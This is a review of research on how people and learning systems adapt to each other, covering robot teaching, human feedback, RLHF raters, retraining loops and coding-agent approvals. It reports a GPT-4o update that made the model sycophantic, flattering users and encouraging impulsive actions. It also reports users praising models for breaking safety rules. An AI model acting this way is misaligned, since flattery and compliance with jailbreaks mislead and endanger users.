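A robot can also influence its teacher by asking for particular demonstrations. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), 26 people taught a simulated robot arm to push a cube past an obstacle. Each person chose the starting positions for ten demonstrations, then gave ten that the robot requested, then chose the starting positions for ten more. For half the participants, the robot first requested starting positions close to the target, then gradually harder ones. For the others, it requested demonstrations of situations where its predictions were unreliable.

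| | Requests from easy to hard | Requests based on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| People who recognised the pattern | 8 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| People who said they changed their strategy | 7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Median change in the robot's success rate, from first ten to last ten | +15 points | 0 |

People seem to learn more from requests they can understand. However, each group's demonstrations trained a robot with that group's own algorithm, and the easy-to-hard algorithm also learned better from an expert's demonstrations, so some of the difference may come from the robot. The study also had no group that gave the same number of demonstrations without requests, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

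People even adapt to robots that only appear to learn. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robot teaching. In some of them, the robot followed a script, but its gaze and movements made it look responsive. People changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing, but none of this affected what the robot did later. Robots can also learn without showing it, and in one of the studies, people who saw no sign of what the robot had learned gave redundant demonstrations.

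Practice without such information may not help at all. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, began by showing in simulation that successful demonstrations can still teach a robot poorly. Their robot learned to copy movements from 30 demonstrations, all of which completed the task. It succeeded at grasping an object 87.5% of the time when the demonstrations were consistent, but 10% of the time or less when the path, the grip angle or the timing varied.

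Sun and colleagues then worked with 20 beginners. Ten practised with an augmented-reality headset that displayed the right path, grip and speed, while the other ten did the same amount of practice without this guidance. Everyone later gave new demonstrations without guidance. Robots trained on the guided group's demonstrations succeeded 75% of the time, up from 14% before practice. For the other group, the rate went from 17% to 15%. Two months later, on a new task with fruit, the guided group's robots succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 46% for the other group's.

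The unguided group gave 90 practice demonstrations, but the researchers didn't train a robot on them, so they had no results to learn from. The guided group learned from the headset, not from watching a robot. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to demonstrate for a particular kind of learner, but not that they would work out how on their own.

The right way to teach also depends on the learner. Ho and colleagues' participants wandered over the safe tiles, which helped an algorithm infer that they were safe. A robot that copies movements, like Sun and colleagues', would probably learn only to wander.

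Corrections can work step by step too. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people corrected a robot arm using language and demonstrations. The robot updated its estimate of what they wanted after each correction, so the next movement they saw reflected all their corrections so far. The paper's method kept performing well over a series of corrections, while the alternatives got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. This comparison is about the robot's learning, so it doesn't show whether people changed how they gave corrections. Praise and criticism raise a further problem, because their meaning can depend on what the robot is doing.

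### Examples in prompts

No published experiment appears to have compared people who could see a language model's mistakes as they revised the examples in a prompt with people who couldn't. The experiments on image generators tested changes in wording, not in examples.

Much of the research on in-prompt examples automates the choice of examples, which leaves the user out. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, treat the choice as a search problem and find good sets with up to 87% fewer calls to the model. In *You Only Edit Once* (2026), a language model decides whether to keep, delete or replace an example.

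The closest experiment with people used programs that infer a regular expression from example strings. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024), participants gave one string at a time and saw the program's guess after each one, so they could choose the next string to correct it. They used both a literal program and one that approximates reasoning about why a person chose those examples. The second program worked well with people, but neither was a language model.

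Researchers have also begun to study whether language models recognise teaching. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes a test in which a model translates a text and then either receives a deliberate correction or accidentally sees another player's translation. The test compares how much the model revises its work in each case.

If the user with two summaries about sales chose them carefully, the model should pay attention to everything they have in common. If she just used the first two she found, it shouldn't conclude that she only wants to read about sales. She can avoid the problem by telling the model to copy the length and ignore the subject.

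## Feedback that changes as the system changes

A user can also teach a model by reacting to what it does, with a thumbs-up, a complaint or a click on "approve". People judge an answer partly against the answers they usually get, so their reaction to the same answer can change as the model changes. If an assistant normally summarises a document in a full page, a user may give a three-paragraph summary a thumbs-up. Once the assistant normally writes two clear sentences, she may give the same summary a thumbs-down, even though her taste hasn't changed.

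Researchers call this policy-dependent feedback because the meaning of the praise or criticism depends on the learner's current policy, or way of choosing actions.

### Praise for doing better than before

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed the effect with a virtual dog. They asked people online to train it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

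The dog followed a script and did not learn. In the first two rounds, each dog behaved badly (walking straight through the green), acceptably (avoiding the green by a long detour) or well (taking the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog took the detour, so all the trainers rated the same first step of that round, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the step | Median rating |
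|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. Ratings for bad dogs differed significantly from those for the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

### Reading feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action:

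A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then carrying on as usual, and V(*s*) is the average value of what the learner usually does there. An action that beats the learner's usual behaviour has a positive advantage. As the learner adopts that action, it becomes the usual behaviour and its advantage shrinks to zero, which would explain why trainers give less praise as training goes on. (They may also just get tired.)

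The formula fits the dog experiment only roughly. When a dog had always taken the detour, taking it again was no better or worse than usual, so the detour's advantage was zero. Trainers still gave it −18.3 on average. They had seen examples of the shorter route before they started and probably judged the dog against that route too.

Suppose that an assistant gives an answer worth 0.6 to the user, and she rates it by its advantage.

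| Worth of the usual answer | Her rating of the 0.6 answer | Right response by the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3 | Give such answers more often |
| 0.8 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | Give such answers less often |

A system that treats both ratings as absolute reward would average them and value the answer at 0.05. This error becomes serious when the system compares answers. Once the 0.8 answers are usual, they get a rating of zero (0.8 − 0.8). Even if one of them was rated +0.5 when it first appeared, ten later ratings of zero would lower its average to 0.045. The system would then rank the 0.6 answer higher and return to it, and the user would lose the better answer because they had stopped praising it.

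MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to avoid this. It takes the person's feedback *f* as an estimate of the advantage, and after each action it adjusts the learner's parameters *θ*:

change in *θ* = *α* × *f* × ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*)

The last term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and *α* sets the size of the step. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. In the example, COACH would move towards the 0.6 answer at first and away from it later, and it would keep the 0.8 answer when the praise stopped.

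If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a version that also gives earlier actions some of the credit. But a trainer has to estimate the learner's policy by watching it act, so real feedback will match the advantage only approximately. Feedback may also give only the direction of a change and not its size, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applies COACH to deep neural networks and limits feedback to −1, 0 or 1.

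MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a wheeled robot with a camera. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. They compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats each piece of feedback as an example of a fixed reward. Using TAMER, they gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. But when they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward, because the single small reward had lowered its estimate of the value of staying still.

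In the robot experiment, the robot changed in response to the feedback, and the trainer changed the feedback as the robot improved. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and reduced the rewards deliberately. The dog experiment used ordinary people but tested only how they changed their feedback.

COACH also relies on feedback about what the learner is doing now. If a developer stores the +0.3 from the example and uses it a year later to train a model whose usual answer is worth 0.8, the rating will push that model towards a worse answer. The rated answer is worth 0.6, so its rating should now be −0.2. Adding the usual answer's worth to either rating gives 0.6 (0.3 + 0.3 and 0.8 − 0.2), but a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down doesn't contain the usual answer's worth.

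### Criteria that form while people judge

In the example, the answer was always worth 0.6 to the user and only her point of comparison changed. Her idea of a good answer can also change as she reads more answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool for setting up automatic checks of a model's output. The model's task was to pick out named things, such as companies, from tweets. Participants graded some of its 100 outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their grades.

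Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most items. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied the hashtag "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike", and had to decide whether the version without the hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

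Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice graded an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, which would make a log of this person's grades look more reliable than it was.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would have stabilised with more time, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts and lay users, and asks how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Researchers could find out by giving two groups different outputs for the same task and then having both grade a third set. If the groups graded it differently, that would mean their criteria depended on what they had seen first.

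EvalGen's checks adapted to the grades, and three participants went back to revise their criteria after seeing the results, which made a short feedback loop between a person and an evaluator. The 100 outputs stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't show a model and a user changing together.

### Ratings meant to steer the system

People may also give feedback for its effect on what the system does next. Someone who enjoys a song might avoid clicking "like" because she doesn't want fifty more of the same kind. Her choice gives some evidence of what she wants to hear later and how she thinks the system learns, but it is a poor measure of how much she enjoyed the song.

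*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a music player that the researchers had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Everyone listened for five minutes as they would on a service like Spotify, then for another five minutes after receiving one of three messages. One message said that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another said that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third gave no information about the algorithm. At the start, the researchers had also told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. The others believed that the study was about the general population's taste.

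| What participants believed | Effect on the number of likes and dislikes |
|---|---|
| The algorithm pays more attention to likes | 2.9 more than with no information |
| The algorithm pays more attention to listening time | 3.0 fewer than with no information |
| They will get personal recommendations | 3.6 more than without this belief |

People who thought the algorithm focused on likes and dislikes gave an average of 11.7, compared with 6.4 among people who thought it focused on listening time. People who expected recommendations also skipped more songs within five seconds, perhaps to give feedback on as many as possible.

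Obedience could explain why people clicked "like" more often after a message about likes, but it explains less well why they clicked less often after a message that mentioned only listening time. If they were trying to improve their own recommendations, the messages should have had a larger effect on those who expected to receive recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Some participants may just have been helping the algorithm learn. In a survey, nearly half of the participants said they try to influence the algorithms they use in everyday life.

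The player chose songs at random during both sessions, whatever people clicked. This let the researchers attribute the differences to people's beliefs, but it means the experiment covers only how users adapt to the system.

People who rate answers to train language models seem to do something similar. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people often changed their judgements when they believed a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own opinions to teach the system norms they thought it should have.

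### Teaching raters what to compare

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of outputs, and an algorithm infers what they value. The algorithm needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. Researchers usually try to find a model that matches how people choose, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose the way the model assumes.

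They compared two main preference models. Under partial return, people prefer whichever sequence of actions collected more reward. Under regret, they prefer the one closer to the best possible decisions. If one person buys a lottery ticket and wins while another sensibly doesn't buy one, the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the winner's actions, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the other person's.

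Regret, which is closely related to the advantage, measures how far an action falls short of the best available one, whereas COACH compares an action with what the learner usually does. If the best possible answer in the earlier example is worth 0.9, the 0.6 answer has a regret of 0.3 whether the assistant's usual answer is worth 0.3 or 0.8. Raters who reliably judged by regret would therefore not change their ratings just because the system had improved.

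Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short paths. The table shows whether each method brought their choices closer to the intended preference model than a control group's.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Closer | Closer |
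| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Closer | Closer |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Closer | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Closer | Slightly closer (not significant) |

The last method only replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making. It is the easiest to use with real raters because the designer doesn't need to already know people's values, as they would to display the right number.

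Choices that fit the preference model usually helped the algorithm learn. But although the people who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, the algorithm learned less from their choices than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the algorithm unable to tell different sets of values apart.

In these experiments the people adapted to an algorithm that stayed the same, and they never saw what it learned from them.

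### Follow-up messages as training data

Chatbot users also give feedback in their next message, for instance by rephrasing a request or writing "that's wrong". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. More than half of these messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. An earlier study had chosen the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback, so the true share is probably lower.

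Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched on a much larger scale in *WildFeedback*, using GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. It found such signs in 12.8% of them, with dissatisfaction (13,582 conversations) more common than satisfaction (5,447). Automatic detection makes many mistakes, though. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their own labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

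Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into training data. Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed, gets an essay and replies "just the date". GPT-4 summarises her preference as something like "prefers concise and direct answers". A model then writes a new answer using that summary as an instruction, and the new answer and the essay form a preference pair. The method produced 20,281 examples, and models trained on them matched users' preferences better in the researchers' tests.

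Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar idea. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. The table shows the results for WildChat on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more detailed ones.

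| Model | Benchmark | Rewritten without the complaint | Rewritten with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B | WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B | WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training a model on complaints helped with short questions but hurt with detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training teaches the model to guess at what users leave unstated, which is unhelpful when users have already stated what they want.

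Praise may be even less reliable. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people trying to get a model to break its safety rules, who praised it for complying so that it would go further. A developer who rewarded whatever users praised would be training the model to comply with such requests.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that follow-up messages are too noisy to be useful. They had two models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. The feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger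 model and 54% for the smaller. Benchmarks that rely on such judges could therefore miss real improvements.

Their figures for real conversations need some caution. The researchers used another model to judge whether each problem was fixed, mostly by checking whether the revision did what the user's feedback asked, which favours revisions written with that feedback in view. The model's judgments also agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evidence is better for answers where the researchers had deliberately inserted errors. For those, kappa was 0.81, and feedback raised the share fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

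Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the developer shouldn't conclude that all pasta recipes should be vegan. Some feedback that looks like noise in general training could still help personalise answers for the person who gave it.

All three studies use recorded reactions to earlier models to improve later answers. They cover only how models adapt to users, since the users never reacted to the later answers. The users' complaints were also about the earlier models' mistakes, which a newer model may not make.

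### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

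The update looked good in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that day and began restoring the previous version the next.

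OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A brief test is particularly likely to mislead if feedback depends on what users are used to. An unusually warm answer may earn a thumbs-up because it is warmer than the last model's, and the same warmth may become tiresome once every answer has it. OpenAI has published no ratings over time that would show whether this happened. (Flattery might also change what users want, which is a separate problem.)

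This episode was a complete feedback loop across a whole product. Users' ratings helped to change the model, and then the new model's behaviour and users' reactions to it led OpenAI to withdraw it. But OpenAI hasn't reported how much the ratings contributed, and calls its explanation an early assessment. It now plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to test for sycophancy before each release.

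### Approving and interrupting coding agents

People who use coding agents give feedback by approving, refusing or interrupting the agent's actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

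Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a change in how people supervise the agent rather than as growing dissatisfaction. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The same objection might therefore appear as a refusal from a new user and an interruption from an experienced one.

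Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a gradual build-up of trust. It also notes that Claude Code required users to approve every action by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, a limitation shared by other comparisons between new and experienced users.

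Approval doesn't always mean that a user has judged the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most of the individual actions were probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't mean users were careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline suggests that people pay less attention as they see more requests.

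Anthropic cited these results in August 2026 when it changed the default for most individual and team plans so that an automated check approves or blocks actions in place of the user. This is also a feedback loop, since users' habits led to a change in the product, but Anthropic made the change and the model did not learn it from users' clicks. The change also affects how researchers can interpret later data. Before August, a session without manual approvals usually meant the user had chosen to trust the agent, but now it may only mean they kept the default settings.

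## When mutual adaptation settles, and on what

It seems natural to expect that a user and a model who keep adjusting to each other will end up understanding each other. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Both sides gain when the model interprets the user correctly.
2. Each side can see whether it did.
3. Each side can change what it does.
4. Their changes do not chase each other.
5. What the system optimises is the user's success.

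If these premises hold, every misunderstanding gives at least one side a reason to change, and the changes should continue until the misunderstandings stop and the pair has conventions that serve the user. Each premise can fail, with different consequences, and a simple game shows that a pair can get stuck even when all of them hold.

### Noticing a misunderstanding and fixing it

In a tangram game, both players recognize a wrong choice as soon as they see the right answer. A chat user sees only the model's output, so she may not notice that a sensible summary leaves out the one figure she cared about. The model gets no sign of the failure unless she mentions it. A misunderstanding persists if neither side detects it, and if only one does, that side has to do all the adapting because the other has no reason to change.

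Seeing a mistake may not be enough either, because a wrong choice shows that something failed but not what caused it. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 saw every mistake they made with the tangrams, but they still did worse than pairs of two people.

Users and models are also limited in how much they can change, since users tend to settle into habits and a model's weights stay the same between releases. But a pair can succeed when only one side adapts. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) studies decoders, programs that turn a person's brain activity into commands such as moving a cursor. It shows that, under its framework's assumptions, a decoder that adapts alongside the user can't do better than the best possible fixed decoder combined with the best possible learning by the user.

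Machine adaptation is therefore useful mainly when designers can't find the best fixed system in advance, as is usual with a chat assistant. A user can learn how a fixed model responds to "short summary", but that won't help if no wording gets her what she wants.

### Two intents and two wordings

A signalling game like David Lewis's shows what can happen when a user and a model both adapt. Suppose the user wants a two-sentence summary half the time and a three-paragraph summary the other half. She can ask for a "recap" or a "digest", neither of which suggests a length. The model picks a length for each word, and both score a point when it is the length she wanted.

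| | Model gives two sentences for "recap" | Model gives two sentences for "digest" |
|---|---|---|
| User says "recap" when she wants two sentences | Always right | Always wrong |
| User says "digest" when she wants two sentences | Always wrong | Always right |

Either pairing works perfectly if both sides use it. Once they do, neither side gains by changing alone, so each pairing is stable.

Now suppose they start with different pairings, and after each round both switch to whatever would have worked in the round before.

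| Round | User asks for two sentences by saying | Model gives two sentences for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "recap" | "digest" | Wrong |
| 2 | "digest" | "recap" | Wrong |
| 3 | "recap" | "digest" | Wrong |

They will go on like this forever, even though both aim to be understood, detect every failure and are ready to change. If the user keeps saying "recap" in round 2 while the model switches, they understand each other at once and have no reason to change again.

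Two partners using different conventions can reach agreement without taking strict turns to switch. If each switches after a failure with probability *p*, independently of the other, the chance that exactly one switches and ends the mismatch is 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.5, so the mismatch lasts two rounds on average. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.18, and the average is between five and six rounds. Being quicker to accommodate a partner can therefore delay agreement. People can also resolve a mismatch by talking about the words themselves, and a user could do the same by telling the model what she means by "recap".

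In some brain-computer interfaces, the user and the decoder take turns adapting. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* describes a procedure in which the decoder stayed fixed for about 15 minutes (five blocks of 20 trials) while the user learned to control it. The user then kept their attempted movements consistent for another five blocks while the researchers recalibrated the decoder.

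Model releases also resemble turns, since the weights stay fixed for months while users adapt, but the next version may be trained on messages written before users adapted. Suppose users who want two-sentence summaries learn that the current version gives them for "digest", so they switch from "recap" to "digest". If the developer trains the next version on messages from before the switch, it will give two sentences for "recap", and users will have to switch back. The same pattern could appear within minutes in a single conversation if the user and the model copy each other's last wording at the same time.

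### When one intent is much more common

The pair can also settle on something worse than either perfect pairing. Suppose the user wants three paragraphs 90% of the time. She now says "recap" whatever length she wants, and the model always gives three paragraphs. The table shows how often she gets the right length.

| | Model always gives three paragraphs | Model gives two sentences for "digest" |
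|---|---|---|
| User always says "recap" | 90% | 90% |
| User says "digest" when she wants two sentences | 90% | 100% |

In the top left cell, neither side gains by changing alone. If she starts saying "digest", the model doesn't respond to it, and if the model starts responding to "digest", she never says it. They would have to change together to reach 100%. All five premises can hold here, so the optimistic argument needs a sixth, that the pair won't stop at a stable point when a better one exists.

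In this table, changing alone makes neither the user nor the model worse off, so the trap is weak. If a user happened to try "digest" for a while, the model would do better by taking her choice of word into account. But if choosing between the words took even a little effort, she would be worse off until the model responded, and she has no way of knowing whether it ever would.

A model that learns from many users also needs them to use words fairly consistently. Suppose 90% of requests are for three paragraphs and 10% are for two sentences. Users say "digest" in 80% of the requests for two sentences, but also in 10% of the requests for three paragraphs, because some of them mean something else by it. A model that gives two sentences for "digest" and three paragraphs otherwise is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 89% of cases. A model that ignores the word and always gives three paragraphs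 is right in 90%. With these odds, following the word improves accuracy only if it is more than nine times as common in requests for two sentences as in requests for three paragraphs.

The 90% is an average over requests, and the same ones always fail, so someone who always wants two-sentence answers would never get them.

### Retraining on what users do

Performative prediction is a theory about models that change the data they are trained to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, it learns partly from the effects of its earlier predictions. A developer who retrains an assistant on users' messages is in a similar position, because users wrote those messages for the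 previous model.

The theory uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The model's parameters, such as its weights |
| *z* | One example from the data, such as a message and the user's reaction |
| D(*θ*) | The distribution of examples that appears once the developer deploys model *θ* |
| ℓ(*z*; *θ*) | The loss, a measure of how badly model *θ* does on example *z* |
| *ε* | Sensitivity: when *θ* moves by one unit, D(*θ*) moves by at most *ε* |
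| *γ* | Strong convexity: the least sharply that the loss curves upwards as *θ* changes |
| *β* | Smoothness: the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as *θ* or *z* changes |

It distinguishes two kinds of good model:

optimal model = the *θ* with the lowest average ℓ(*z*; *θ*) when *z* comes from D(*θ*)

stable model *θ*\* = the *θ* with the lowest average ℓ(*z*; *θ*) when *z* comes from D(*θ*\*)

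A model is stable if it performs better than the other candidates on the data that users produce in response to it. Retraining on that data returns the same model, so the process stops there. To find the optimal model, the developer would instead have to compare the candidates, each on the data that users would produce in response to it.

Perdomo and colleagues analyse a developer who deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model with the lowest loss on it, and repeats. They prove that this converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

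*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Each retraining then cuts the distance to the stable model to at most *εβ*/*γ* of what it was. If that ratio is 0.8, at most 11% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. Roughly, the process settles if users respond mildly to changes in the model (small *ε*) and the loss has one clear minimum that doesn't move much when the data change (large *γ* compared with *β*).

Mutual adaptation can still settle on a bad outcome. Suppose users can add background notes to their requests, such as who will read a summary. The model gives these notes a weight *θ* between 0 and 1. Users write more notes when the model gives them more weight, in an amount *n* = 0.8*θ*. The benefit is *nθ* − *θ*²/2, where the second term is the harm from relying on notes that may mislead. The loss is the negative of the benefit, so *β* and *γ* are both 1 and *ε* is 0.8, which satisfies the condition.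 For any given amount of notes, the best weight equals *n*, so each retraining multiplies the weight by 0.8.

| Weight on notes | Notes users write in response | Benefit | Benefit the developer expects from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0 (the stable point) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each retraining looks like an improvement when measured on the data the developer has. Users then respond to the model giving notes less weight by writing fewer of them, and the benefit falls. The process ends in the worst possible result, with a model that ignores notes and users who don't write any.

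*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one, and that the gap between it and the best model can be arbitrarily large. In the paper's example, the stable model is the worst one whenever *ε* is greater than *γ*/(2*β*). If *ε* is also less than *γ*/*β*, retraining always converges on that model.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove, more reassuringly, that stable and optimal models lie within 2*Lε*/*γ* of each other, where *L* is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as the data change. This limit is useful when users respond only slightly. In the example with notes, *L* is 1 and the limit is 1.6, which is too large to be informative because two weights between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1.

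### Where chat assistants depart from the theory

The theorem assumes that D(*θ*) stays fixed, so the same model must receive the same messages whenever the developer deploys it. But a chat user who learned to ask an old version for "two sentences" will probably keep doing so with the new one, so the messages a model receives depend partly on which models came before it. New users also keep arriving with their own habits.

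Memory also means that two users with different histories are not using quite the same system, even if the weights are identical. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that people who use a chatbot with memory respond to a version of it that their own earlier behaviour helped to create. They suggest that by the 500th interaction, the user has a meaningfully different chatbot from the one she had at the tenth. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the size of this difference.

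The condition on the loss fails as well. Strong convexity means that the loss has a single minimum with steep enough sides, but the loss of a large neural network has many minima, and a small change in users' messages could lead training to a different one.

The remaining assumption is that small changes in the model cause small changes in what users do. No published study appears to have estimated *ε* for a chat assistant, and people may respond abruptly. Suppose all users add "keep it short" when the default answer exceeds three paragraphs, and none do otherwise. A developer who trains on their messages makes the default short. Nobody then asks for short answers, so the next version is long again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same pattern, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 and no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative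 Prediction* (2026) points out that abrupt responses are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of three conditions, on sensitivity, smoothness and convexity, fails. An assistant and its users may still settle in that case, but the convergence theorem is no reason to expect it.

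### How fast each side learns

When a user and a model both correct the same error, they can overshoot, even if either correction would have worked alone. Suppose a model gives six sentences and the user wants four. She asks for two fewer, and at the same time the model's memory lowers its usual length by two, so she gets two sentences. Both then add two, and she is back at six. If she corrects a share *u* of the error each time and the model corrects a share *m*, each round multiplies the error by 1 − *u* − *m*. The length reaches four sentences after one round if the shares add up to 1, but it keeps alternating between two and six if both correct the whole error.

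Experiments with muscle signals show that how fast the machine adapts matters in practice. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), 14 people followed a moving target with a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles. Electrodes on the skin recorded the muscle activity, and a decoder turned it into cursor movements. The decoder started with random settings and adapted either slowly or fast during each five-minute trial.

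Both sides adapted. The relationship between muscle activity and intended direction changed significantly within trials for all 14 people. They also did better in the second half of the session with the same decoder settings, so they were learning something that lasted from one trial to the next.

People followed the target more accurately with the slow decoder throughout the trials, and their accuracy improved more. With the fast decoder, they adjusted their own cursor control less. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for users to keep up. The experiment tested only two speeds, and the users' own learning speed was unknown, so it doesn't identify the best decoder speed.

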